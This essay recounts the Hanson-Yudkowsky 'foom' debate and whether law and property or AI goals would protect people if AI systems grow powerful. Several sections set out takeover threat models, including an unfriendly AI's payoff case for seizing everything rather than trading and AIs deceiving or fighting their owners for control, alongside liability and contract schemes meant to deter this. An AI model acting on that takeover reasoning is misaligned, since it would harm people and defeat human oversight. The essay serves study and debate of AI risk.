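# Law and property or AI goals: what shapes the outcome when many AI systems grow together

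## The 2008 debate and the terms it used

In November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about how machines as capable as people would arrive, and whether one such machine might outgrow the rest of the world within weeks. Most of the argument concerned speed. An underlying disagreement was whether law, markets and property would determine how people fare if many AI systems grow together, or whether the outcome would depend on the goals of those systems.

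The blog, Overcoming Bias, dealt with systematic mistakes in people's thinking. According to Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* entry, its subjects ran from cognitive psychology and microeconomics to "even a bit of Artificial Intelligence now and then". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange, along with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and held a research post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the small research organisation that later published the book, on what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for people. The two debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to LessWrong.

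### What "foom" meant

"Foom" was the debaters' word for a very fast rise in an AI's ability, driven by the AI improving itself. In "Fund UberTool?", posted on 12 November, Hanson explored the idea through an imaginary company whose tools help to improve one another. The company sells little while developing its tools, keeps its main improvements to itself, and plans to emerge with costs so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the mouse and hypertext in the 1960s as part of a plan to use better tools to make better tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders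 and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count, because its gains never made the team enough faster at engineering to speed up the next round of gains. Human brains stay the same as science improves, whereas an AI able to rewrite its own code would have no such fixed part. Using an analogy from nuclear physics, Yudkowsky supposed that each improvement leads to k further improvements of the same size. If k is 0.9, one initial improvement produces a total of ten (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), and progress dies away. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and growth continues until something else runs short. A small change in k can therefore determine whether an AI stagnates or takes off.

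Hanson did not find the mathematics persuasive. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, yet overall growth is still usually steady and exponential. A model with two factors and no diminishing returns will run to infinity whatever it describes. He also calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it about a millionfold, and he thought a takeover of the world would need far more than that.

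In "Setting the Stage" (18 November), Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not appear within a century, and that some people should be working out how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-written AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson expected emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains, to come first.

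Hanson often described Yudkowsky's scenario as taking about a week. Near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky corrected him. In his scenario, people would work for some years to bring an AI to a critical point. The AI would then improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it acquired nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule), and it would keep growing after that.

### One winner or many

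In "Wrapping Up", posted on 7 December, Hanson concluded that the sticking point was "locality". In a local takeoff, one project or system pulls far ahead of everyone else, as the imaginary tool company planned to do. In a shared takeoff, many advance together. Yudkowsky thought Hanson had in mind a large population of specialised AIs that trade knowledge and skills, so that the AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy all improve together, as in today's world but with a much shorter doubling time. He doubted this would happen, because AIs with different designs would find it hard to use what the others had learned, and improvements would stay where they arose. Hanson expected designs to converge, writing that new technologies begin in a dizzying variety and then settle on standards that let builders share. Neither man could resolve the disagreement using the AI systems that existed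 in 2008.

Two more terms describe where a takeoff may end. In a multipolar world, such as the present system of sovereign states, no single AI, firm or state can overrule all the others. A singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, is a world order with one decision-maker at the top. In "Singletons Rule OK" (30 November), Yudkowsky gave deliberately varied examples: a superintelligent AI that alone possesses nanotechnology, a federated world government with its own military, and a galaxy-wide operating system whose master account is controlled by an 80% vote of the populace. So a singleton does not have to be a machine or a tyrant, and a shared takeoff can end in one if the parties bind themselves to a common authority. Yudkowsky's fallback, in case no AI could improve fast enough to take over, was something like that, with emulated people living under a constitution and the majority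 in control.

Readers have disagreed about who won the debate. The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing through most of the book, though he was not sure that Yudkowsky had refuted the Engelbart case. He attributed the difference to method, since Hanson extends past trends while Yudkowsky reasons from mechanisms. A 2016 post on Econlib, written in response to a claim about rapid gains in AI capability, named Hanson the winner of the foom debate. Both verdicts concern the takeoff and do not address what would protect people after it.

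### What makes a winner win by a lot

Hanson began "Friendliness Factors" (16 November) by imagining several firms competing to make the next generation of a product, such as a lawnmower or cell phone. He asked how much better the best firm would do than the second best, the average or the worst. He listed fifteen factors that could affect the gap and invited readers to add more.

Many of these factors widen the gap. Competitors who start with unequal resources finish further apart, and further still if past wins make the next win easier. A prize worth much more than the resources needed to seize and defend it favours whoever gets there first. A design that depends on a few crucial choices produces more uneven results than one that depends on many small ones. Other factors narrow the gap. If firms buy inputs from each other, a winner's suppliers share in its gain. If information leaks, rivals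 copy the leader, and shared standards make the leaked information easier to use. Having more competitors reduces the best one's lead over the second best but increases its lead over the average.

Three items on the list concern law and property. Antitrust rules may stop a few firms from winning too much. Legal barriers may have the opposite effect by preventing competitors from sharing standards, information or inputs. If firms own large stakes in each other, they may mind less when another wins. In this list, law affects how big the winner's lead becomes. Hanson was not yet writing about law as a protection for those who end up far behind.

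He drew some comfort from history. The common ancestor of all living things seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals, but farming and industry produced much less unequal results among competitors. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily.

Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's use of "unfriendly" for an innovation that let one competitor severely dominate the others. He used "unFriendly" to describe an AI's terminal values, the things it pursues for their own sake, and the behaviour that finally results. He said a mind more powerful than any other could be quite friendly if it "doesn't run around killing people or telling them what to do". Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. Yudkowsky then accepted that every factor on the list affects how much, and how soon, one needs to worry about an AI's values. He added several more, including "recursivity", the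 speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further growth. He focused mostly on recursivity, and Hanson answered that he saw no more cumulative advantage in AIs than in human teams with tools.

The misunderstanding mattered because the remedy depends on the danger. Keeping the competitors roughly equal in power is the remedy if the danger is dominance. But if the danger lies in the AIs' values, many equally powerful AIs that care nothing for people may be no safer than a single one, and a dominant AI with good values may be safe.

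### From speed to leverage

Leverage is how much a given effort made now changes the long run. A takeoff by a single system would greatly concentrate it. Suppose a laboratory writes a seed AI, a first AI able to improve itself, whose starting design and goals carry over into what it becomes. If it outgrows everything else, it becomes a singleton that no court can hold to a contract and no rival can restrain. How people live from then on depends almost entirely on its goals, so the few programmers who wrote them will have had more leverage than anyone before them.

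If many systems grow together, the goals of any one of them matter less, because the others can resist it or refuse to deal with it. The institutions among them may then matter more. Institutions here are the rules that govern dealings between parties and what enforces those rules, including courts, contracts, markets, property and states. Hanson gave the example of a pit bull, which he suggested a neighbour may keep without perfecting its character, provided the neighbour can pay enough damages if it hurts someone. He wanted AI developers to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could likewise pay for plausible harms. Insurers who feared a large claim would test the product and slow its development.

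In "Two Visions Of Heritage" (9 December), Hanson contrasted the two pictures. In his own, the future inherits a mass of accumulated innovations, and competition shapes the abilities, beliefs and values of individuals who each matter little. In the picture he attributed to Yudkowsky, a team of geniuses builds a seed AI that takes over the world, and the team's design and wishes matter more than everything else the past has left. Yudkowsky protested that this did not represent his views "even poorly", so the description is better evidence of how Hanson saw the stakes than of what Yudkowsky believed. Yudkowsky asked in return what good Hanson expected the future to contain if values kept changing until almost nobody shared his own.

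Spreading power among many AIs does not by itself show that institutions would shape the outcome. Yudkowsky had already argued on 3 December that a community of AIs might share improvements freely and still leave people behind as a group, because biological brains cannot take the upgrades. AIs that keep one another in check would not necessarily do so for people's benefit. Hanson's position therefore requires both a shared takeoff and a reason to expect that the rules among AIs would continue to cover humans.

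### Projects and products

Hanson separated two dangers in "Friendly Projects vs. Products" (5 December). He began with Imperial, a board game that looks like a war game but whose players are bankers trying to profit from the fighting. A banker whose nation is threatened can go to war or simply buy control of the attacker. Hanson liked this as a model of how modern economies reduce conflict.

"Project friendliness" concerns how unequal the results will be for the people in the race, and how the winners will treat the losers. Projects can merge, share information or buy stakes in one another, and the main obstacle is ordinary human distrust. "Product friendliness" concerns whether the things they build will cooperate with their makers or rebel. Hanson thought developers have strong reasons to avoid a rebellion, so the main cause of failure would be poor judgement, with a team overestimating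 its control over its creatures. He granted that there was some case for wider regulation, since a project might capture a larger share of the gains from cooperative creatures than it would bear of the losses from extremely destructive ones.

Yudkowsky answered at once that product friendliness was his concern. Hanson then added a note to the post, saying that the trouble would come from the most overconfident project leaders. If every project took the problem seriously, he wrote, all would isolate their AIs, test their values and slow down as needed. He suggested prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes and the prices combine what they know, as one way to build a believable consensus about the danger. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little. He argued that an AI's final values would have to be exactly right at the start and stay unchanged through perhaps a billion changes the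 AI made to itself. Tests could not guarantee this, he said, because later conditions would differ from those of the test. He called the problem mathematical above all. Hanson asked why watching an AI pass through near-human levels would reveal nothing useful about its later values.

Shareholdings and contracts can calm a rivalry between projects because the people in them are already subject to the courts. But relying on law to restrain an AI that rebels against the project that built it assumes that the AI is also a party to the legal order and will remain one.

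### Law and property in the 2008 posts

The 2008 debate touched on law and property only in passing, mostly late and often in the comments. No title in the list of posts in LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* contains either word. In "Total Tech Wars" (29 November), Hanson observed that most conflicts in modern society take place within systems of peace and property, where winners seldom do others much harm. Yudkowsky argued in a comment under that post that an unfriendly AI with a decisive lead would gain more by taking than by trading. In "Wrapping Up", Hanson suggested that emulations would spare humans mainly to protect the institutions that kept peace among the emulations. Yudkowsky answered that AIs could easily coordinate to exclude people from the system. Hanson did not argue directly for putting law before values until 2009.

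Two positions grew out of that side thread. The institutional view is that shared law and property protect people better than trying to fix what AIs want. The goals view is that what the most capable AIs want decides the outcome, regardless of the law.

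## Hanson's case for putting law before values

Hanson set out the institutional view in full in 2009, but two parts of it already appear in the 2008 posts: an account of how rivals come to treat a new technology as a war, and a guess about which property claims a far richer future would still honour.

### How a race can become a war

Yudkowsky's scenario about rival states prompted the post "Total Tech Wars" in his exchange with Hanson. In the scenario, one state develops working emulations of researchers a day before anyone else. With advanced nanotechnology, the emulations might be running at a hundred thousand times human speed within an hour. Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave such a lead with a private firm.

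Hanson answered that people can describe any new technology as a conflict, since some gain more from it than others, and can describe any conflict as a total war. A side that expects its opponent to accept only total victory will tolerate little dissent at home, put all its resources into growing or fighting, and refuse to cooperate. Its rivals then have reason to do the same. A total war, Hanson wrote, "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". Total war need not involve shooting, because the best plan may be to grow quietly and convert the gains into military power only at the end.

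Hanson granted that emulation was the largest disruption he could foresee, and that its size depended on the order of the inventions. If scanning and modelling mature while computers are still expensive, emulated workers will displace people gradually as computing gets cheaper. If the last modelling breakthrough comes when computers already cost far less than human wages, the group that makes it could suddenly become enormously rich. How the group uses its wealth depends partly on whether it thinks it is at war. Hanson hoped that emulation firms would seek profits for their shareholders and let themselves become dependent on one another, each expecting the others to do the same. He warned that people could also come to see the new beings as the enemy, and would try to delay their arrival or make them slaves who could not fight.

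Yudkowsky thought that whether one party can take everything depends on the technology. If progress is smooth, nobody dominates even if rivals share nothing. If it is steeper, a project that hoards its discoveries can pull ahead of everyone, but sharing prevents this. He thought nanotechnology was probably in this second group, and he accepted that expectations could be self-fulfilling there. He believed that AI progress has cliffs, meaning that even after years of sharing, one more discovery could give its owner the option of taking over the world. Hanson replied that this claim needed a very good argument, because it made AI far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology. If Yudkowsky was right about the cliffs, a peaceful attitude among developers would not be enough to prevent a takeover.

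### Which old claims would survive

"Two Visions Of Heritage" also has a short passage on property that contains much of Hanson's later case. He imagined a system in which a few consortiums owned every word and concept and charged for each use, which would give them almost all the world's income. He argued that no such system exists partly because nobody would enforce it. For the same reason, he did not expect future societies to enforce rules that gave most of their income to a few "ancients", his word for people who live on from an earlier era.

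However, Hanson thought future people would probably enforce limited claims, such as a claim to a plot of land or to sunlight, simply to keep the peace among themselves. Ancients who produced nothing would then receive a tiny fraction of all income, which would be plenty to survive on in such a rich world.

Yudkowsky asked Hanson to describe how a poor majority of AIs would come to reject a legal system that favoured the ancients, and how they would replace it. Hanson answered that he would consider writing a post about rebellion against legacies. The question is awkward for him because his argument holds only if the AIs can throw out an overbearing claim without making modest claims unsafe. Hanson seems to reason that a modest claim takes little from the majority, while overturning it would unsettle claims that the majority also relies on.

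Hanson was relaxed about the future having different values from his own. He gave the example of emulations who are only mildly upset at dying because many recent copies of them live on. He could see why they would feel that way, and it did not seem terrible to him. If values will change anyway, people need a way to live safely among minds that do not share theirs, and Hanson looked to law to provide it.

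### Choosing a country

Hanson made the full argument in "Prefer Law to Values", which Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* dates to 10 October 2009. He had asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want in future. Most wanted weak robots that would stay below people in status and have no values of their own. Two dozen experts he met at a workshop were mostly willing to accept very capable robots, but agreed that the robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed something.

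Hanson compared the choice to moving abroad. People forced to leave their country would want to be near people they know and like, in a place that has a use for their skills, sells good things cheaply, and keeps theft and violence down. They would hardly look for a country whose inhabitants are short, stupid and sickly, or choose one by reading surveys of the inhabitants' values. People choosing somewhere to retire would worry less about whether anyone wanted their skills, but they would still care about prices and safety.

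Hanson applied the same tests to immigrants. Natives gain most from newcomers who are capable and keep the law. The newcomers' values matter somewhat, since a hiker may not want neighbours who crowd the trails, and someone with unusual tastes in food gains from neighbours who share them. He granted that a large number of immigrants could pose a more serious problem if they voted to overturn the law or were unhappy enough to revolt. Otherwise, he thought it mattered much more that immigrants were peaceful and productive than that they shared the natives' values.

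Hanson argued that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be as able as possible, because able partners are worth more, and should want a law that both sides accept for settling disputes. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will have few skills to offer and, like retirees abroad, will need their hosts to respect their property. Hanson thought this respect would depend on robots using the same law among themselves as with people. If they did, he thought humans could have a long and prosperous future, comfortable though not central, whatever else the robots wanted.

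A retiree, however, chooses among countries whose courts already protect foreigners. Hanson's readers asked why robots would maintain such courts, and many commented on robots exterminating people. He replied the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, with an example from his 1994 essay "If Uploads Come First". Short people could in principle kill all the tall people tonight, but they would then have to worry that blond people might be next. Tall people are also well mixed into society, and some are the short people's best friends. He noted that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and slaveholders.

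Hanson's reassurance depended on robots remaining well integrated into society and gaining power gradually and peacefully, with the law respected at each step. Under those conditions, he saw no more reason for robots to exterminate people than people now have to exterminate retirees. In his 1994 essay, he had already argued that people should let uploads, another word for emulations, live and work among humans, and borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions. He thought that banishing uploads to space, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property might be especially unwise.

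### The argument in five premises

Taken together, these posts rest the institutional view on five premises.

1. Growth is shared. Without a shared takeoff, the most powerful AI would be beyond the reach of any court.

2. Capable AIs need law among themselves. In "Wrapping Up", Hanson argued that people cooperate on the largest scales because they dislike risk, because fighting destroys the resources they are fighting over, and because institutions enforce deals that benefit both sides. He expected even selfish AIs to need such institutions. This premise gives AIs a motive to keep courts and property that does not depend on their caring about people.

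3. The same law will cover people. Hanson relied here on precedent risk, the danger to those who expropriate one group (that is, take its property by force or by changing the rules, without fair payment) that others may later do the same to them. Without this premise, the AIs' legal order may be excellent and of no use to humans.

4. A small share suffices. Hanson did not expect people to go on earning wages in the later period, or to own most of the wealth. He expected their fraction to be tiny and the total to be vast. If a tiny fraction could not buy food, space and safety, people might starve while everyone obeyed the law.

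5. Law-abidingness is easier to secure than right values. A law-abiding AI keeps to the law in pursuing its goals, whether from fear of penalties or because its makers built it to. The first four premises could all be true and still leave it sensible to work on values first. This one supplies the reason to put law ahead of them, although critics reply that obedience is itself a value somebody has to build in.

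The premise that AIs will need law among themselves largely depends on the premise that growth is shared, because a system with no equals has nobody to keep the peace with. Hanson supported the step from law among AIs to law that covers people mainly by analogy with tall people, retirees and the very old. Katja Grace, in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, complained that he had claimed several times that law was humans' best protection without offering much explanation. She expected laws to work while AI was about as powerful as people and to fail once it was far more powerful, though she later changed her mind somewhat.

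The fifth premise compares law with attempts to fix what AIs want, so it is easier to defend than a claim that law will work. Hanson can admit that legal protection may fail, as long as those attempts would fail more often or cost more.

### Paying the next generation

Hanson made that comparison openly in his exchange with the philosopher David Chalmers, who had written a paper on machines more intelligent than people. In April 2010 Hanson complained that worrying about how much robots' values differ from human values distracts people from more useful measures. He recommended making the line between "them" and "us" less prominent relative to other divisions, and using the same or similar institutions to keep the peace within and between the two groups.

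Hanson's longer response appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* as *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012). In the abstract, he describes the conflicts that worried Chalmers, between more and less capable minds, as common conflicts between generations. In the conclusion, which he quoted in his blog post *Chalmers Reply #2*, he wrote that the most promising remedy was strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts. An older generation can use such contracts to save for its later years and to pay the young, cheaply, to preserve particular loyalties. For example, a fund might pay AIs each year for as long as they maintained a nature reserve or looked after the remaining humans.

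A contract of this kind protects people only if someone still enforces it after its signers have become weak. Hanson proposed starting early and enforcing such contracts consistently, until the practice was deeply embedded in the law. Later generations would then hesitate to break them, for fear that contract practice in general would break down, along with the larger social orders built on it.

Chalmers's ideal was an AI that people could prove would always keep certain benign values and pass them on to every system it created. Hanson thought that even attempting this would require strict controls on every later generation. He thought contracts were easier and safer, with many successful precedents in history, though he acknowledged that they would not work in every scenario. But those precedents come from human generations, who share a biology and have usually known their elders personally.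 An AI's loyalty to the people who paid for it would have to depend more on the payments.

### Insurance against losing work

Contracts and property rights protect people who own something. Hanson acknowledged in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* that most people own little besides their ability to earn wages, so a sudden loss of jobs could leave them to starve or depend on charity. He proposed a plan for giving them a claim on the remaining wealth.

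The plan starts with a precise definition of the event. Hanson suggested a fall in labour force participation from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years, by some set date. A fund then buys assets likely to keep their value whether or not the event happens, such as global index funds of shares, bonds and property, and splits each holding into two claims. Workers buy a claim to the whole holding if the event happens, and investors buy a claim to it if the date passes without the event. For a $100 holding, workers might pay $4 for their claim and investors $96 for theirs. The fund takes no risk either way, since it already owns the asset, and the prices give a rough public estimate of the event's probability, here about 4%.

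Hanson calculated that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. At fair odds, that premium would pay out only one year's wages. A worker who never found another job would need several times as much cover, unless investments grew very quickly after the event. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that people would still suffer if mass unemployment transformed society for the worse, and Hanson answered that the more people held insurance, the less bad society would become. Hanson also thought that regulations might prevent companies from selling such insurance to workers, and that most of the effort might go into overturning those regulations. Like the retirement comparison, the plan relies on property rights surviving the change it insures against.

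### Charging for near misses

In his 2023 post *Foom Liability*, Hanson also proposed a policy for the scenario he considered least likely. He said he was less worried than some about extreme dangers from AI in the near term, but wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk was high and do little harm if it was low.

A foom that ends in human extinction requires many things to go wrong together, so Hanson reasoned that there should be many more near misses than catastrophes. In a near miss, an AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or fight its owners for control and lose. Courts can't collect damages after human extinction, but they can punish near misses, and an owner who takes care to avoid near misses also makes extinction less likely.

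He wanted strict liability, under which an owner pays for harm however careful the owner was. Courts already apply this standard to dynamite and pet tigers, where it is hard to judge how much care is enough. Owners would have to carry insurance, as he had suggested in 2008. They would also owe extra damages under a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the amount owed and H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum above zero and F is a multiplier above one, and Hanson left the values of both open. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

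- the AI was improving itself
- it was acting as an agent
- it had a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from people other than its owners

If M is $1 million and F is 2, the bill for an accident that costs its victims $100,000 and involves none of these conditions is $1.1 million. With all eight conditions, the bill is $281.6 million, because each condition doubles it. The fixed sum M makes even a nearly harmless episode expensive if it closely resembles the start of a takeover. In June 2024 Hanson added that much of the money should go to a more diffuse recipient than the victims, presumably so that nobody would profit from being harmed.

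Yudkowsky's response was unusually warm. "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide," he wrote, "I could see it actually helping." A reply on the Bayesian Investor blog, also titled *Foom Liability* (2023), says the scheme at first seemed close to a total ban on artificial general intelligence. On reflection, the post backs it as a modest improvement on any likely pause or ban, and suggests that the most ambitious laboratories should have to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. It argues that whoever bears the liability would have better reasons than politicians to study the risks carefully. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a related change to the law that would let people sue AI companies over disasters that were nearly catastrophic. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) compares his plan with Hanson's.

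The scheme penalizes human owners while they still control their systems, so it does not depend on AIs respecting the law. However, it works only if near misses happen first and somebody notices them. If the first serious takeover attempt succeeded, nobody would have learned anything from the penalties. The formula also shows that Hanson still cared about values although he preferred law, since a large change in an AI's values is one of the factors that would make its owner pay more.

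### Hanson's position in 2025

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) replied to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the day it came out in September 2025. He had not changed his mind. By his summary, they argued that an AI's makers learn little from training it about what it will want once it is far more powerful, and that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill people. He objected that the same reasoning would condemn any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. When some people told him that AIs might change faster, he answered that human culture also changes values quickly, and that he did not see why clock time should matter rather than the pace of events as the creatures themselves experience it.

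Hanson particularly doubted the book's claims that joy and happiness are very rare among possible minds, that people can't predict anything about an AI's later behaviour from its training, and that people can influence AIs only at the start. He wrote that there might instead be a long period in which people react to what AIs do and reward some behaviours over others. He had made a similar point about timing in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he said that for most problems it is better to wait until they appear in a substantial form, though he allowed for exceptions.

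Readers argued about Hanson's doubt about prediction when Vasco Grilo reposted the piece on a forum in January 2026. Falk Lieder thought that people's taste for ice cream and artificial sweeteners was foreseeable, because evolution had given them rough detectors for useful things and new products triggered those detectors. Erich Grunewald replied that this reasoning would not have led anyone to predict poetry, chess or monasticism. The disagreement also matters to the institutional view, because if training reveals nothing about what an AI will later want, it cannot show that the AI will want to obey the law, and people would have to rely on penalties and rewards alone.

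In 2009 Hanson argued that differences in values matter little where a shared law holds. His 2025 post argues instead that fear of changed values, taken seriously, would also apply to humanity's own descendants, and it does not return to law, contracts or property. Hanson suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares were untroubled by change among humans because they thought culture mattered little compared with DNA. A reader could accept the 2025 argument and still doubt that courts would protect anyone from human or AI descendants.

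## Yudkowsky's case for putting the AI's goals first

A court can restrain a party that would lose more by breaking the law than it would gain. Hanson expected AIs to stay in that position because they would grow up among equals whose cooperation they needed. In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky described how a party could very quickly reach the point where it would gain more than it lost. When a laboratory today makes a chip 50% faster, somebody still has to build a factory before the advance matters. If nanotechnology could rebuild everything at once, the same advance might set off an international military crisis. And if the researchers were emulations running on those chips, they would do all their later research 50% faster. Yudkowsky thought such a world would need some extra force to keep it stable, but he did not claim that it could never be stable. He remarked that the Victorians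 might have had the same doubts about a world with intercontinental missiles.

Yudkowsky also argued that an AI with a decisive lead would take what it wanted rather than trade for it, that a world of many unrestrained powers would be bad even if none of them came to dominate, and that a future whose inhabitants do not share human values would contain little of value. A reader can reject any one of these arguments and still accept the others.

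### Ten units or a thousand

In his comment under "Total Tech Wars", Yudkowsky imagined an unfriendly AI that has just gained a decisive lead. It can get 10 units of whatever it values by sharing its technology and trading, or 1,000 by taking over the universe. He thought simple decision theory clearly favoured taking over, and asked Hanson whether he agreed, or whether this was "true but forbidden to speak".

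The next day, in "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky set out what the comparison assumes. The AI must have a real option of taking over. It must not already be bound by a treaty, such as one the parties enforce by reading one another's source code or by constant monitoring. And its goals must not include people's welfare. His examples were AIs whose only goal is to make paperclips or sort pebbles. Such an AI would use every resource it could reach, including the atoms in human bodies, even if it hated no one.

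The last assumption matters most to the goals view. Yudkowsky repeated here that a dominant mind with other goals need not harm anyone. If the technology allows an AI to take over, the AI's goals determine what it does.

His two figures were only illustrations, and they compare outcomes that are certain. An AI that might fail would have to allow for that. If p is the probability that a takeover succeeds, and F is what the AI gets if it fails, then trying beats trading when

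1,000p + F(1 − p) > 10

If failure leaves the AI with nothing, F is 0 and any chance of success above 1% is enough. If failure is as bad for the AI as success is good, F is −1,000 and the chance must be above 50.5%. Penalties can therefore deter an AI that has something to lose and might well fail, but their effect shrinks to nothing as success becomes certain. The result also depends on how much the AI can use. A paperclip maker can always use more metal, but an AI that needs only a modest amount of property would gain little from the other 990 units.

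Hanson replied that if "unfriendly" meant an AI that saw itself in a total war, then of course it would fight rather than trade, but Yudkowsky had not yet defined the word. The conditions in "Singletons Rule OK" mostly define it, and an AI could meet them without thinking it is at war.

A better objection came from Hanson's 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky", which he had reposted two days before the comment. In it he complained that futurists imagine factories, space colonies and AI projects that need almost nothing from outside. Real producers depend on a worldwide division of labour, and a small group that cuts itself off becomes far less capable than one that stays connected. If that remains true, an AI that seizes everything destroys much of the value of what it takes. Yudkowsky answered that ordinary computers do most hard calculations on their own processors, even though sending data elsewhere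 costs almost nothing, but he admitted that this example proved nothing. Whether an AI would still gain from trading with people in particular is a separate dispute about the economic principle of comparative advantage.

### Smooth, steep or with cliffs

The payoff argument applies only if some AI gets the option to take over. Hanson suspected that talk of a winner-take-all race could create such a race. Yudkowsky replied by distinguishing three technological landscapes.

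| Landscape | If projects hoard discoveries | If projects share discoveries | Can expectations decide the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates | No |
| Steep | One project pulls ahead and dominates | The leader controls too little of the progress to dominate | Yes |
| Cliffs | One project can take over | One project can still take over after a further discovery | No |

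Fear can be self-fulfilling only in the steep landscape, because that is the only place where the choice between hoarding and sharing decides whether anyone wins. In that landscape, a member could also leave the sharing agreement, keep reading what the others publish, and add its own private advances.

Yudkowsky placed AI among the cliffs partly because he thought feedback was strong and designs could not easily use one another's improvements, the same reasons he gave against a shared takeoff. He also thought that people already had a lot of computing power they did not know how to use well, and he expected larger gaps between projects because AI depends more on insight. The payoff argument cannot establish these claims about how AI research works. A critic can grant that a paperclip maker with a decisive lead would take everything and still deny that any system will get such a lead.

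### A world with nobody in charge

In "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky also objected to the outcome Hanson seemed to prefer. He argued that if no AI ever pulled ahead, and many agents could rearrange matter as they liked and attack one another, they would have to spend huge amounts of energy on defence and deterrence. Without a central system of property rights to sell off the universe, they would race to seize it, and most would become frontier colonists who gather resources only to send out more colonists. Yudkowsky took this picture from two of Hanson's papers, "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998) and "The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier" (2008).

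His other complaint was that nobody could prevent private cruelty. He imagined a serial killer's software descendant who owns a computer powered by a whole star, fills it with captive minds and defends it against all rescuers. He argued that a future that actually prevents slavery or child abuse must have some way to stop agents from doing certain things with their own computing power. He concluded that every satisfactory outcome needs at least some stable rules that hold everywhere.

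Yudkowsky's case is partly an argument for institutions, since his fallback is a constitution under majority control. He disagreed with Hanson about who would enforce the law. Hanson relied on many parties upholding it because each needs it, but Yudkowsky did not think that would stop either the race or the cruelty. His own constitution also depends on values, because a majority will protect captives only if the voters, and any copied and edited minds that succeed them, still care about captives.

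Readers argued about both points in the comments under *Singletons Rule OK*. A commenter named Russell thought the torturer was an easy case, because a hundred neighbours could aim star-powered lasers at him and force him to accept their terms. Shulman answered that punishing him would leave the punishers worse off, so agents shaped by competition to do nothing but multiply would not bother. Russell replied that the punishers could seize some of the offender's resources, and that space might fill up before evolution had enough generations to produce such agents. Yudkowsky asked how the neighbours would know, since captive minds would not be visible from outside a star system. Russell answered that a healthy society can roughly account for how its members use their resources. That is plausible, but members would have to accept inspection, and some authority would probably have to require it.

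Another commenter, Chris, feared any government with absolute power and preferred rival powers, even with "lots of incidental casualties". Even a democratic singleton would need founders, and he saw no reason to trust them to give up the chance to be king. One reader replied that power corrupts humans but would not corrupt a properly designed AI. This shifts the worry to the designers, as that reader partly conceded. Shulman thought uncertainty about morality favoured a singleton, because it can dissolve itself, while nobody can recall a wave of colonists.

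Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose its kind, but he was wary of the war that creating it might require. The exchange weakens the case for relying on a balance of power alone, but it does much less to weaken the case for what Hanson wanted, which was a balance of power whose members also keep and inspect a common law.

### What would be good about it?

In his remaining argument, Yudkowsky concedes even more to Hanson by assuming that many AIs grow together, keep the peace, and honour old property rights. Under "Two Visions Of Heritage", he asked what good such a future would contain if almost no one in it valued that good for its own sake. On the face of it, a future in which very few agents share your values should hold very little of what you value. If Hanson could name nothing good that would survive, Yudkowsky wrote, people should accept almost any risk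 to prevent that future.

He defended the idea behind the question more fully in January 2009, in the essay *Value is Fragile*, now online at Read the Sequences. He argued that human value has many parts and that losing just one can ruin the rest. A mind with nearly every human value except the dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that prized the feeling of discovery, but did not care whether it had discovered anything, could give itself the feeling. A third mind might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky was unsure whether that was possible.

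Yudkowsky thought the wish to welcome many kinds of mind is itself a human value, so a future that loses human values would probably lose that wish too. This was his answer to the objection that other minds would find their own pursuits worthwhile and that preferring human ones is provincial. He did not object to a galaxy of strange beings who trade goods he could not imagine and live lives he could not understand, and he thought the future would look like that if things went well. But he argued that variety and sentient life will exist only if somebody wants them, and he thought most possible minds would not. They would explore just enough to find a good option and then repeat it.

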